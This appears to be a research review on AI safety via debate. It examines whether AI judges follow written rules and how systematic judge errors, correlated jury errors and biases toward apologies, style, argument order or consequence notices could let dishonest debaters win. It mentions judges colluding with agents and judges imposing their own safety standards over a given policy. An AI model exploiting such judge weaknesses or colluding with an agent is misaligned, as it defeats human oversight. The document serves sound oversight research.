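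For yes-or-no leaf claims, the two bounds can be added. If people are wrong about 1% of the claims and the simulation disagrees with people on another 1%, the simulation is wrong about at most 2%. Its error rate could be lower, because it may disagree with people on the same claims that they get wrong. However, these percentages must hold for the claims that debaters steer towards, and rates measured on a random sample of claims may be a poor guide to those.

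#### Does human judgement match reality?

Buhl and colleagues suggest supporting the claim about H with trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can compare human verdicts with known answers. They caution that good results there may not carry over to fields without known answers, where people may also have unnoticed biases.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that people make systematic errors as debate judges. In the study, 369 people each read one AI debate about the culprit in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had changed one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, by making them longer, filling them with jargon, adding logical fallacies or changing which information came first. The evidence in the story stayed the same. These changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage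 points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2 points). The researchers manipulated the right and wrong sides equally often, so the shift did not depend on which side was right. The study was too small to establish an effect for any one technique.

Liu and colleagues had screened the manipulated debates with six AI models, regenerating each debate until at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Arguments selected for their effect on AI judges therefore also swayed people. This suggests that H and S can share systematic errors, which a developer would miss by checking only whether the two agree.

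#### Does the simulation match human judgement?

Instruction following matters most for the claim about S. In the formal theory, the rules are part of M, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes as corresponding to a natural-language plan or "set of instructions to follow" that consults human judgement on particular questions. A prompted judge that has seen no human verdicts can match people only by applying the written rules as they would. Suppose the rule is to decide only the final claim, and people follow it. If the AI judge fails to apply the rule whenever a debater opens eloquently, S has a systematic error about H, and debaters will learn to exploit it.

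Conversely, people might misapply a rule that the AI judge follows correctly. S would then be closer to the truth than H, but a developer who measured only agreement with people would count the difference against the AI judge.

Buhl and colleagues' main worry about S is that a capable judge might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the agent. They suggest ruling this out by showing that the judge lacks the necessary abilities. But a judge that systematically failed to follow instructions could do the same damage without intending to.

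M can also go wrong when every leaf verdict is right, if a debater changes the meaning of a word between sub-claims. A judge who sees only the final claims would not notice the change.

#### How low is low enough?

Buhl and colleagues leave open how low the systematic error would have to be, but they explain that it depends on Z, the number of bad actions needed to cause an unacceptable outcome. Because they can't tell where the reward is wrong, they assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible. If an agent takes 1,000 actions in one run and the system's error rate, ε, is 0.5%, the developer should expect about five bad actions and assume that their effects combine. That might be tolerable if sabotage took fifty bad actions, but not if it took three. Their sketch therefore applies only to low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can't do much damage.

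As an extra check on the agent's final research paper, a version of the model debates it several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every debate. If a false paper had an independent 10% chance of passing each debate, it would pass five in a row once in 100,000 tries. A false paper that exploits a systematic error would pass all five. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* formally makes the same distinction between random and systematic error. M can correct for noise in H by sampling H enough times, but M also has to be robust to systematic error, which may require changes to the protocol.

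Buhl and colleagues don't think a developer could make a strong safety case of this kind with current techniques. They expect good human input to be among the hardest parts.

### What later theory proves

Most of the later theory still assumes a reliable judge and addresses other problems. Li and colleagues, for example, represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that gives a fixed yes or no answer to any question. The debaters and the judge can all consult it, and the aim is to solve hard problems with few consultations. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* also uses an oracle. These proofs take the oracle's answers as given, so they do not establish a limit on the damage when human judgement, or an AI judge standing in for it, is systematically wrong.

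Prover-estimator debate is meant to stop a dishonest debater from winning with an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither debater can find in a reasonable time. Its guarantee depends on a stability assumption. As Buhl and colleagues state it, small changes in the probabilities fed into the computation must not change its outcome. Suppose a conclusion holds only if 100 independent sub-claims are all true. If each sub-claim has a 99.9% chance of being true, the conclusion has a 90% chance. If each has a 99% chance, the conclusion has only a 37% chance, so the argument is unstable. A conclusion that depended on the average of the 100 probabilities would barely change.

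According to Buhl and colleagues, the protocol returns no answer to an unstable question. This makes it less useful but avoids false answers. Stability would also help with a judge whose probabilities are slightly off, but not necessarily with one that is confidently wrong about a leaf claim, because that error is large.

*Debate is efficient with your time* defines Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits that a verifier must inspect to decide a debate correctly. If a circuit with *s* logic gates can compute the answer, the verifier needs at most log(*s*) + 3 bits, which is about 23 bits for a million gates, using base-2 logarithms. The paper also proves that PSPACE/poly is exactly the class of problems a verifier can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length. This class is roughly PSPACE with a limited amount of extra advice for each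 input length.

This keeps the judge's workload small, but it also means that the outcome can depend on a few bits. If a judge needed to read all 23 bits correctly and had an independent 1% chance of misreading each, it would misread at least one in about 21% of debates. A systematic error could be worse, since the debaters write the transcript and can put the decisive bits where the judge is likely to misread them. The definition requires a correct decision, so the theorems do not cover either kind of misreading.

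### Juries and shared mistakes

According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that a jury of diverse judges could reduce the risk. A larger jury doesn't help if its members share the same biases. The paper also argues that the crucial test is how the judge performs in the worst case among the claims a debater could steer towards, which average performance can hide.

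The earlier calculation shows why using diverse judges could help. Suppose three judges each misapply a rule to a fixed 1% of arguments, independently of one another. The majority is wrong only when at least two of them fail on the same argument, which happens for about 0.03% of arguments. A liar with 200 attempts then succeeds about 6% of the time instead of 87%. If a tenth of each judge's errors are common to all three, the liar succeeds about 22% of the time, and if all their errors are, the rate returns to 87%.

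*SLMJury* (2026) gives a general formula for a jury of *K* judges, each with error rate ε, where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The variance of the jury's error is

ε(1 − ε)[1 + (*K* − 1)ρ] / *K*.

When the judges' errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance shrinks as the jury grows. As ρ approaches 1, adding judges stops reducing the variance. Dividing *K* by the term in square brackets gives the equivalent number of independent judges. For example, nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to about 1.05 independent judges.

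Measurements outside debate suggest that AI judges' errors are highly correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries that used a single Qwen3 model, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Juries that mixed model families still did worse than independent errors would predict. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent votes. The best three-judge jury in *SLMJury* was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

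Better ways of combining votes can't fully correct for judge error. *RoPoLL* proves that a single corrupted judge can distort ordinary polling without limit, and proposes a method that tolerates corruption in up to half the jury. But this method doesn't help when most of the jury makes the same mistake, which is the kind of mistake a dishonest debater looks for.

Carro and colleagues tested juries of AI judges on debates about scientific and technological developments, prompting some judges to start with a true belief about the topic and others with a false one. On juries made up entirely of Claude Sonnet 4, going from three judges to seven produced no significant gain. Discussion among the judges could even favour the wrong answer. On three-judge juries, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. Discussion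 raised accuracy from 58% to 64% on seven-judge juries drawn from several models, but those judges also had different personas, so the gain may not have come from mixing models. The debaters argued for assigned statements and did not search for the jury's weaknesses, so the experiment measured average rather than worst-case performance.

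## Do AI judges apply the rules in their prompt?

AI judges usually apply written rules that agree with their training or are unrelated to it, but they often fail to apply rules that contradict it. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that change the rules and keep the case the same. A judge that follows the rules should then change every verdict the new rules affect and no others. Other experiments keep both the rules and the case the same and change something irrelevant, such as the layout of a policy or the style of an answer, which should not change any verdict. Nearly all of this work tests judges that grade requests, answers or the behaviour of AI agents for safety or quality. None of the experiments in this section used debates.

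### Changing a safety policy

Alloula and colleagues tested changed rules most thoroughly. Their thirteen judges were ten general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and three models fine-tuned to classify safety. Each judge read a user's request and a policy, and was told to answer "YES-UNSAFE" or "NO-SAFE" without explaining. The researchers ran every judge five times and took the majority verdict on each request.

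One of their datasets contained 779 requests people had written in French, Arabic, Japanese or Korean. The standard policy covered misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate. It always treated child sexual exploitation as unsafe. On the other topics, it allowed neutral information and prohibited more harmful content. Professional annotators had recorded each request's topic and severity separately, so the researchers could also work out the right verdict under a different policy.

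The researchers wrote two such policies. One classed everything about self-harm as safe and everything about sex as unsafe, and the other classed any mention of the five topics as unsafe, however neutral. They also wrote a deliberately absurd policy that classed only ball sports as unsafe. The table shows how the right verdict depends on the policy. Its first request is the researchers' own example, and the others are invented.

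| Request | Standard policy | Self-harm safe, sex unsafe | Any mention unsafe | Only ball sports unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Where can I find resources on self-harm?" | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Safe |
| "Write a post glorifying extreme dieting" | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | Safe |
| "How do schools teach sex education?" | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
| "Explain the offside rule in football" | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |

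The shortfall mentioned earlier came from the two altered safety policies, under which the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts when they should have changed more than 15%. Scored against the correct answers under the altered policies, the judges were up to 15 percentage points less accurate than under the standard policy.

The count of changed verdicts is a rough measure of compliance. It overstates compliance by including changes in the wrong direction. It can also understate compliance, because a judge that had wrongly called a neutral request unsafe under the standard policy didn't need to change that verdict under the stricter one. The drop in accuracy has neither problem, and it confirms that the judges were failing to apply the new rules.

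Nobody would have noticed this under the standard policy, since the judges were about as accurate without it.

### Priors or misunderstanding?

A judge might ignore a new policy because it doesn't understand the policy or the request. The absurd policy helps to rule this out. The researchers generated 240 short texts: 100 about ball sports, 40 about other sports and 100 about unrelated subjects such as photosynthesis. Most judges classified more than 95% of them correctly, but two of the fine-tuned safety judges, Meta's Llama Guard and Nvidia's Nemotron, did much worse.

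The researchers then applied the ball-sports policy to the 779 multilingual requests. None mentioned sport, so all of them were safe under the policy, even the harmful ones. Most judges again gave the right verdicts, but the two Claude models, Nemotron and a small model called Tiny Aya each got more than 15% wrong. Alloula and colleagues put the Claude models' errors at 15% to 35%. These models could evidently understand a rule about ball games, since they were not among the poor performers on the sports texts, but they still called some harmful requests unsafe that were safe under the policy. A developer might welcome this in a safety filter, but a debate judge that behaved this way would decide some cases by its own standard.

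In a further test, the researchers replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "category A" and "category B" but kept the same criteria. Performance barely changed under the standard policy. Under the two altered policies, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts as before, though still fewer than they should have. The requests and criteria were no simpler, so the words "safe" and "unsafe" had most likely led the judges to apply a standard they had learned in training.

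The A/B prompt also specified, for each topic, which content belonged in each category, and it ended with a rule for combining the topics. The original described content as high or low severity and left the judge to turn this into a verdict. Some of the improvement could therefore come from clearer instructions. However, three rewordings of the original prompt had little effect on most judges' accuracy, so wording alone probably doesn't explain a doubling.

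Judges that adapted more to one altered policy tended to adapt more to the other, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.65 across three datasets. GPT-5.2 was consistently among the judges that adapted most, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet among those that adapted least. A model's score on a standard test of instruction following did not predict how accurately it judged.

Priors also affected how the judges used examples in the prompt. On the multilingual requests, adding a few worked examples raised the average F1 score only from 0.68 to 0.71, and swapping the safe and unsafe labels on those examples lowered it only to 0.69. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of unsafe requests a judge catches with the share of its flags that are correct. On a public dataset of AI responses, mislabelled examples lowered the score more, from 0.69 to 0.57, mainly because of a few weaker judges.

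The judges made more use of the prompt when it covered things they didn't know. The researchers collected 194 English requests that used slang or referred to events after July 2025, later than most of the models' training data. Adding a short note explaining the unfamiliar material raised the average F1 score on these requests by 0.06, and by 0.19 for one model. Judges also changed more verdicts on requests containing rare words. They seem to rely on their training unless they lack the relevant knowledge, in which case they use the prompt.

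### Detailed criteria and ordered rules

An earlier study of quality grading suggests that judges can also do without much of the guidance they receive. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025) gave AI judges three levels of instruction in *Evaluating the Evaluator*. In the shortest prompt, they requested a quality score from 1 to 5. In another, they named a criterion, such as "logicality". In the fullest, they named the criterion, defined it and described what would earn each score. They then measured how well the judges' scores correlated with human ratings on eight datasets covering 34 criteria. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

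The correlation for GPT-4 Turbo was 0.414 with the general prompt, 0.468 with the named criterion and 0.469 with the full description. For another model, Phi-3 Medium, the full description lowered the correlation from 0.367 to 0.334. The researchers also tested perplexity, a measure that uses no instructions and is higher when a model assigns lower probabilities to the words in a text. On criteria about writing quality, perplexity had a correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.44 for prompted judges.

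The judges may have followed the full description despite these results. The human raters' idea of a coherent text was probably close to the one the models had learned, so a judge that read the description and one that skipped it would give similar scores. The description helped more where the criteria were less standard. On two datasets of short stories, where raters scored qualities such as surprise, it raised the average correlation from 0.262 to 0.318 and from 0.273 to 0.340. Still, a judge given a long set of instructions may not be using them.

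Some rules are harder to apply because they have to be taken in order. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, built a test called ContextualJudgeBench from 2,000 pairs of answers, each based on a source text. The judge had to choose the better answer as follows:

1. If one answer declines to respond, decide whether the source text justifies declining.
2. If both respond, prefer the one that is more faithful to the source.
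3. If they are equally faithful, prefer the more complete one.
4. If they are equally complete, prefer the more concise one.

Xu and colleagues showed each judge every pair of answers twice, once in each order, and gave credit only if it chose correctly both times. Random guessing would score 25%. The best of the twenty judges, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, scored 55.3%. On questions about a source text, it scored 84.4% on pairs decided by faithfulness but only 15.3%, worse than guessing, on pairs decided by conciseness. In the conciseness pairs, the correct answers were on average less than half as long as the wrong ones, and the researchers suggest that a bias towards longer answers made these pairs harder.

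The researchers also gave the judges only the criterion that mattered for each case, instead of the full list. This helped most with conciseness and justified refusals, but the overall gains were small, so working through the list was only part of the difficulty. Many judges apparently either couldn't apply that criterion reliably or preferred longer, more substantive answers even after reading it.

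The judges sometimes reached correct verdicts using the wrong criterion. The researchers had GPT-4o read the explanations that six judges gave for their correct verdicts and identify which criterion each had used. Accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points when only correct verdicts that used the right criterion were counted. GPT-4o could have misread an explanation, and an explanation may not reflect how the judge reached its verdict. The result still matters for debate, where some rules also give one consideration priority over the rest, such as the rule that one refuted point is enough.

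### Judges that did adapt

Other judges have responded strongly to a change of policy. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had five judges read records of AI agents' actions and decide whether each agent had behaved safely. The researchers compared a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks. The strict policy used phrases such as "must not" and "any violation", while the lenient one used "should avoid" and "clear and significant violations".

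The five judges' verdicts clearly depended on the policy they were given. Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of each judge's verdicts on 200 cases. Of the 516 changes, 515 were from unsafe to safe, as the lenient policy required.

A judge whose verdicts shift in the right direction may still have changed the wrong ones. Human annotators had labelled the cases under both a strict and a lenient standard, and the researchers chose their main pool of 300 so that the two labels differed for half of it. If the 200 cases had the same mix, an ideal judge would have changed about 50% of its verdicts. Claude Haiku 4.5's 32% would then be too low, and DeepSeek-V3.2's 70.5% too high.

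This is still far more movement than Alloula and colleagues found, and several differences between the studies could explain it. Weng and colleagues compared two policies at opposite ends of a scale, while Alloula and colleagues compared each altered policy with a standard one. The cases also differed. Models may have no firm view on whether an agent took too much risk with someone's files, especially when half the cases are ones where people's verdicts depend on the standard. They receive much more training on whether a request about sex or self-harm is acceptable. A phrase like "clear and significant" also lets a judge keep its own idea of what is harmful and apply a higher threshold, whereas the policy that defined self-harm content as safe and sexual content as unsafe required judges to abandon that idea.

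### Changing only the wording of the rules

Weng and colleagues also rewrote their policy without changing its meaning. They changed the sentence structure, replaced words with synonyms, or moved the exceptions from the middle of the text to a section at the beginning. They used each rewrite only after three people agreed that it preserved the policy's scope, exceptions, strictness and three other features.

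AI judges can give different verdicts on identical prompts, so the researchers sent each prompt three times and measured how often the verdicts differed. They subtracted this rate from the rate at which verdicts changed after a rewrite. The table shows the results for moving the exceptions, the rewrite that had the largest effect on three of the five judges.

| Judge | Verdicts changed by strict-to-lenient switch | Verdicts changed when nothing changed | Extra changes when exceptions moved (percentage points) |
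|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 6.8% | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 0.7% | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 5.0% | 9.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 1.1% | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | 6.3% | −0.8 |

In one case, an agent had refused a plainly illegal request. A judge gave the same verdict every time under the original policy, but reversed it when the exceptions came first, although none of them applied. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers and notes from a review committee also changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe, perhaps because the details made the policy look more official.

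AI judges seem to mostly follow the meaning of a policy, though its layout adds a smaller error. In Weng and colleagues' results, even for the three judges most sensitive to moved exceptions, changing the policy from strict to lenient affected roughly five to seven times as many verdicts as moving the exceptions did, after subtracting the changes that occurred anyway. These results don't support their conclusion that judges respond about as strongly to cosmetic changes as to real ones.

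GPT-5.6-sol, the largest and newest of the five, changed no more verdicts after a rewrite than without one. The researchers still rate it as fragile, partly because 31% of its changed verdicts occurred on clear cases after a rewrite that preserved the meaning. Since the rewrites produced no extra changes overall, many of the changes in that 31% could be the judge's ordinary inconsistency.

### Telling the judge what is at stake

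A judge's prompt may also contain information that should have no bearing on the verdict. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested what happens when a judge learns that its verdicts have consequences for the model it is judging. They assembled 1,520 responses to prompts from three collections. HarmBench and WildGuard contain harmful or adversarial requests, and MT-Bench contains general questions. The responses were of four types:

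- safe and helpful answers;
- borderline answers, which were subtly harmful or misleading;
- refusals;
- openly harmful answers.

For example, a safe answer about household chemicals warned readers never to mix bleach with ammonia, while a borderline answer described the reaction between them as general knowledge and left out the warnings.

Three judges labelled every response as safe or unsafe under four conditions, for a total of 18,240 judgments. In the neutral condition, the researchers used a system prompt that told the judge only that it was a helpful assistant. In each of the other three, they added a short notice with one sentence about consequences. The consequence was retraining for models with consistently low scores, permanent removal from use for those models, or deployment to millions of users for models with consistently high scores. The responses and the request for a verdict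 were the same in all four conditions.

The largest shift on the two safety collections came from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 judging 150 borderline answers to HarmBench prompts. It called 33.1% of them unsafe in the neutral condition and 23.3% after reading the notice about deployment, a difference of about fifteen answers. The researchers had expected this notice to make judges stricter, since approving a harmful model would expose millions of people to it. For this judge and these answers, the threat of permanent removal also had less effect than the threat of retraining, the opposite of what they had expected.

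Greater leniency sometimes corrected a judge's mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B, another judge, wrongly called 10% of the safe HarmBench answers unsafe in the neutral condition, and each of the three notices reduced this to 7.3%. But the notices about removal and deployment also reduced the share of openly harmful answers it caught, from 96% to 92%.

#### How strong is the evidence?

The paper's overall statistical test covers 72 comparisons on HarmBench and WildGuard. The paper reports 58 in the lenient direction, which would be very unlikely if both directions were equally probable, but this count includes comparisons in which nothing changed. The detailed results show 46 shifts towards leniency, 16 towards strictness and 10 comparisons with no change. Adding the unchanged comparisons to the lenient ones would make the count 56, not 58. Without the unchanged comparisons, there are still nearly three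 lenient shifts for every strict one. The test also treats the comparisons as independent, although each set of three used the same neutral verdicts. If a judge happened to be unusually strict in the neutral run, all three notices would appear to make it more lenient.

The effect also depended on the dataset. On HarmBench, 30 of 36 comparisons moved towards leniency, with an average shift of about 2.7 percentage points. On WildGuard, 16 of 36 moved towards leniency and 13 moved the other way, with an average shift of about half a percentage point. Gupta and colleagues' results fit a modest effect on some kinds of material better than the systematic bias they describe.

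The study did not measure how often the judges changed their verdicts when the prompt stayed the same. This matters most for DeepSeek-R1, which ran at a setting that makes its output vary. The largest individual shifts were statistically significant, but they were picked from about a hundred comparisons, some of which would probably look significant by chance. All three judges were open-weight models, so the results may not hold for the leading proprietary ones.

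The researchers also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it had considered the notice. They found none in 4,560 judgments, and concluded that reading a judge's reasoning would not reveal the bias. But they searched for a fixed list of words and phrases, so they could have missed a judge that expressed the same thought in other words. The search also may not have worked properly, because it found no matches at all even though the list included ordinary words such as "consequence", "production" and "permanently". These would probably appear occasionally in thousands of discussions of crime and dangerous chemicals, whatever the judge thought of the notice.

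The judges had no written safety policy, and the prompt did not tell them to disregard consequences. The experiment therefore shows that irrelevant information can influence a judge with vague instructions. A judge with a precise policy, or a debate judge explicitly told to ignore what happens to the debaters, might be less affected.

### Apologies, style and position

Judges can also respond to features of an answer that the rules don't mention. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked eleven judges which of two answers was safer, or whether they were equally safe. In one test, both answers contained the same full harmful response, but one began with an apology and a statement that the chatbot could not respond. The right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo strongly preferred the version with the apology, whose wins minus losses equalled 97% of all comparisons. Nine of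 the eleven judges favoured the apology, one was almost neutral, and Command R preferred the version without it.

Refusals commonly begin with an apology, so a judge that has learned to associate apologies with safety will usually be right. In this test an apology did not indicate a safer answer, but most judges still chose the answer that had one. The effect was smaller when the two answers came from different models and really differed. In that case, adding apologies to one model's answers shifted its overall win rate by up to 15 percentage points, while changing the order of the answers shifted it by up to 29. Lengthening an answer without changing its meaning had little effect in this setting. The judges that agreed best with people were not necessarily the hardest to mislead.

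Changing only the style of a response can make a judge miss harmful content. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite 100 responses as bullet points, news or stories. Human annotators who had not seen the original labels gave the new versions the same label in at least 99% of cases. Of four fine-tuned safety judges, HarmBench's missed 12% of the harmful responses in their original form and 36% as stories. ShieldGemma's rate rose from 50% to 70% and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard missed slightly fewer but raised more false alarms. Only 50 of the responses were harmful, so the largest increase was twelve responses. These judges were also specialised classifiers, which may behave differently from general models with written instructions.

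*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found a similar problem on a larger scale. It used 6,642 human-verified labels to test judges on answers from different models and different attempts to bypass safety training. Both change how an answer is written, and together they often reduced the judges' performance to nearly random. Many of the attacks appeared more successful than they were because the judge mistook harmless answers for harmful ones.

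### Repeated runs and stated reasons

Some judges give different verdicts on exactly the same input, even at temperature zero, where a model always chooses its most probable next word. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's experiments, GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts between runs, Llama 3 70B changed 4.2% and GPT-4o changed 3.1%. Most of the other judges changed less than 1%. The researchers attribute this to servers processing requests in varying batches, which slightly alters the calculations. These differences can change a verdict only when the judge gives two answers almost equal probability. The changes largely cancelled out, and each model's overall win rate moved by less than one percentage point, so in a debate this would be relatively harmless random error.

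A judge can be consistent without following its instructions, for example by always answering "safe". *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on the same AI responses in six languages. For advice in regulated fields such as finance and for automated decisions about people, Command A gave the same safety verdict across languages 98.7% of the time. But it gave nearly every response the same verdict, so chance would have produced almost as much agreement. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.09. The judges also interpreted the same question differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of these responses unsafe, on the grounds that an AI shouldn't give such advice at all, while the other judges called most of them safe.

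A judge may also reach the same verdict for different reasons each time. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had AI judges check whether two workplace writing tools had followed their own instructions. Over repeated runs, the judges gave the same verdict more than 99% of the time. But when a rule involved counting words, as few as 19% of the runs gave the most common justification, because the judge kept reporting different word counts. This measure is strict, since it treats 155 and 156 words as different reasons even though both satisfy a limit of 200. Still, someone who read only one explanation could easily mistake an invented word count for a real check. The reasons were more than 90% stable when the judge only had to find particular items in the text, and 35% to 83% stable for rules about matters such as tone.

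### How far do these results carry over to debate?

Whether an AI judge applies the rules of debate depends on how strongly they conflict with its training. Safety grading is close to a worst case, because developers train models extensively on what is safe. A debate judge may have no view on an obscure factual question, and the experiments with recent slang suggest that it would then use what the debaters tell it. The ball-sports experiment also suggests that models can apply an arbitrary rule when they have no reason to prefer another.

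However, a judge can have a prior about how to judge as well as about the answer, and several debate rules probably conflict with what models learn in training. The poor results on conciseness show that a rule can conflict with a model's preferences even when the subject is harmless. The safety experiments don't show which debate rules conflict with a model's training. To find out, researchers would have to change the rules, keep the transcript the same and see which verdicts change.

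Developers also can't simply copy the A/B trick. Debate judges often already choose between answers labelled A and B, and those neutral labels don't hide the subject of the question. If a debate is about whether a drug is dangerous, the judge will recognise the subject from the first speech. Relabelling might still help with rules about the process. For instance, developers could ask the judge whether a transcript meets condition A instead of who argued better.

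Debate also adds two participants who want to influence the judge. In the experiments above, nobody reminded the judge of a rule it had overlooked. An honest debater could do so, for example by pointing out that an opponent's long answer never addressed the objection. A dishonest debater could apologise, tell a story or warn of terrible consequences if it lost. Gupta and colleagues put their notices in the system prompt, which models learn to treat as coming from the developer, so the same words from a debater might have less effect. But a debater can try many versions, so even a small average effect could be worth exploiting.

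Alloula and colleagues told their judges not to explain their answers, whereas a debate judge can go through the rules in writing before it decides. This might help the judge detect when a rule conflicts with the answer it would otherwise give. But o1 and DeepSeek-R1 both reason before answering, and they still made the errors described above.

Most of the models are also out of date. The experiments on apologies and position used models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations, and the newest judge that Alloula and colleagues tested was Tiny Aya, a very small model from March 2026. The closest to a replication on a recent frontier model is Weng and colleagues' test of GPT-5.6-sol, in which harmless rewrites caused no extra changes and all the changes under the lenient policy were in the right direction. Results from one model on one kind of task are not enough to show whether more capable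 judges follow instructions better. The test also didn't require the model to call something safe that it was trained to treat as harmful, which is where earlier judges most often failed.

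## How well have AI judges decided debates in experiments?

AI judges can decide debates accurately, but mostly when the debaters know or notice something that the judge doesn't. When the judge already knows the answer, a debate adds little, and it can make a weak judge much less accurate. Nearly all the experiments measured accuracy, so they often can't show whether the judge followed its rules in reaching a decision. In all but one early study, the debaters were not trained against the judge and could not learn from its mistakes, so the results are probably better than a developer would see during training.

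### Early experiments, 2023 and 2024

In an experiment by Khan and colleagues, two debaters who could read a story argued over a question about it before an AI judge that could not read it. The AI judges chose the right answer 76% of the time after a debate and 48% of the time, about chance, without one. For human judges, the figures were 88% and 60%. The AI judges' priors could hardly explain the improvement, so the judges must have used what the debaters wrote, though not necessarily as instructed. A judge that accepted every quotation, verified or not, could have scored just as well if the honest debaters had better quotations.

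Kenton and colleagues added tasks in which nothing was hidden from the judge, such as mathematics and logic. Their judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to argue for a randomly assigned answer. But debate clearly helped, compared with letting the judge answer alone, only when the judge couldn't see the text. On the other tasks the results were mixed, and accuracy could fall when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them. A judge that ignored the debate and answered from its own knowledge would score the same as a judge answering alone, so where the two scores were close, they don't show whether the judge used the debate.

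Comparisons with consultancy also depend on how readily the judge believes what it reads. Human judges often went wrong in consultancies because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). One early AI judge was more credulous, believing a lone consultant about 90% of the time. If the consultant is wrong in half the cases, such a judge can't score above 60%, so almost any debate result will look good by comparison. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, therefore trained a calibrated judge, meaning one whose stated probabilities match how often it is right. Judge accuracy rose as the debaters learned to win, but not as consultants learned to persuade. This judge learned its standard from training examples, so the result is only weak evidence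 of whether a prompted judge follows written rules.

### People and AI judges on the same questions

Carro and colleagues compared human and AI debate judges in 2026. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up because such flights weren't viable. Each false statement fitted a broader false belief, in this case that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

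Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended statements the researchers assigned. Each had three turns of up to 100 words and had to argue consistently from the broader belief that matched its statement. The judges chose a statement before and after the debate.

Of the 92 people who judged a debate in the main condition, 19 switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 switched the other way. Accuracy rose from 20% to 44% among people who had started with the false broader belief, and from 62% to 70% among those who had started with the true one. If the debate had only confused people, both groups would have moved towards 50%, but the second group moved away from it. The overall increase was statistically significant, though neither group's increase was by itself. Among another 80 people, who heard from a single consultant instead, accuracy fell from 51% to 49% while average confidence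 rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

Even after the debate, 53 of the 92 human judges were right, which is not clearly better than chance.

The AI judges started out much more accurate. Without debate, GPT-5.2 chose the right statement 85% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 93% of the time, probably because the facts were in their training data. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 90%, the only statistically significant gain among the five proprietary models. Gemini 3 Flash rose to 96%, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed little, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop was just short of statistical significance.

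The contrast between people and the best AI judges disappears when improvement is measured by the share of mistakes that debate removed. Debate cut GPT-5.2's wrong answers from 30 out of 198 to 19, a 37% reduction, and cut the human judges' error rate by 28%. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with debate but was still right far more often than the people were. In this experiment, debate helped people and did not reliably help AI judges, but that doesn't mean people were the better judges.

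High accuracy here is also poor evidence that a judge took the debate into account. Claude Sonnet 4 would have scored 85% by keeping its first answer in every debate, more than it scored after reading the arguments.

#### Small models and the order of the arguments

Three small open-weight models judged less accurately after the debate. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 74% to 63%, Qwen2.5-7B's from 68% to 59%, and Gemma-3-4B's from 72% to 48%. Only Gemma's decline was statistically significant.

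Much of this damage came from the order of the arguments. Carro and colleagues showed every debate twice, once with the argument for the true statement first and once with it second. Gemma was right 68% of the time when the true side came first and 27% of the time when it came second, so it picked the first side about 70% of the time, whether or not that side was right. Llama's accuracy dropped from 83% to 42% when the true side came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant effect of order in the version of the experiment where the researchers checked for one.

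This is one of the few results in the study that bear directly on instruction following. The researchers told the judges to weigh the strengths and weaknesses of both sides' arguments, an instruction that doesn't favour the side that comes first. The arguments were the same in both versions, so a judge that changed its verdict was using something other than the stated rule.

#### Judges told to hold a false belief

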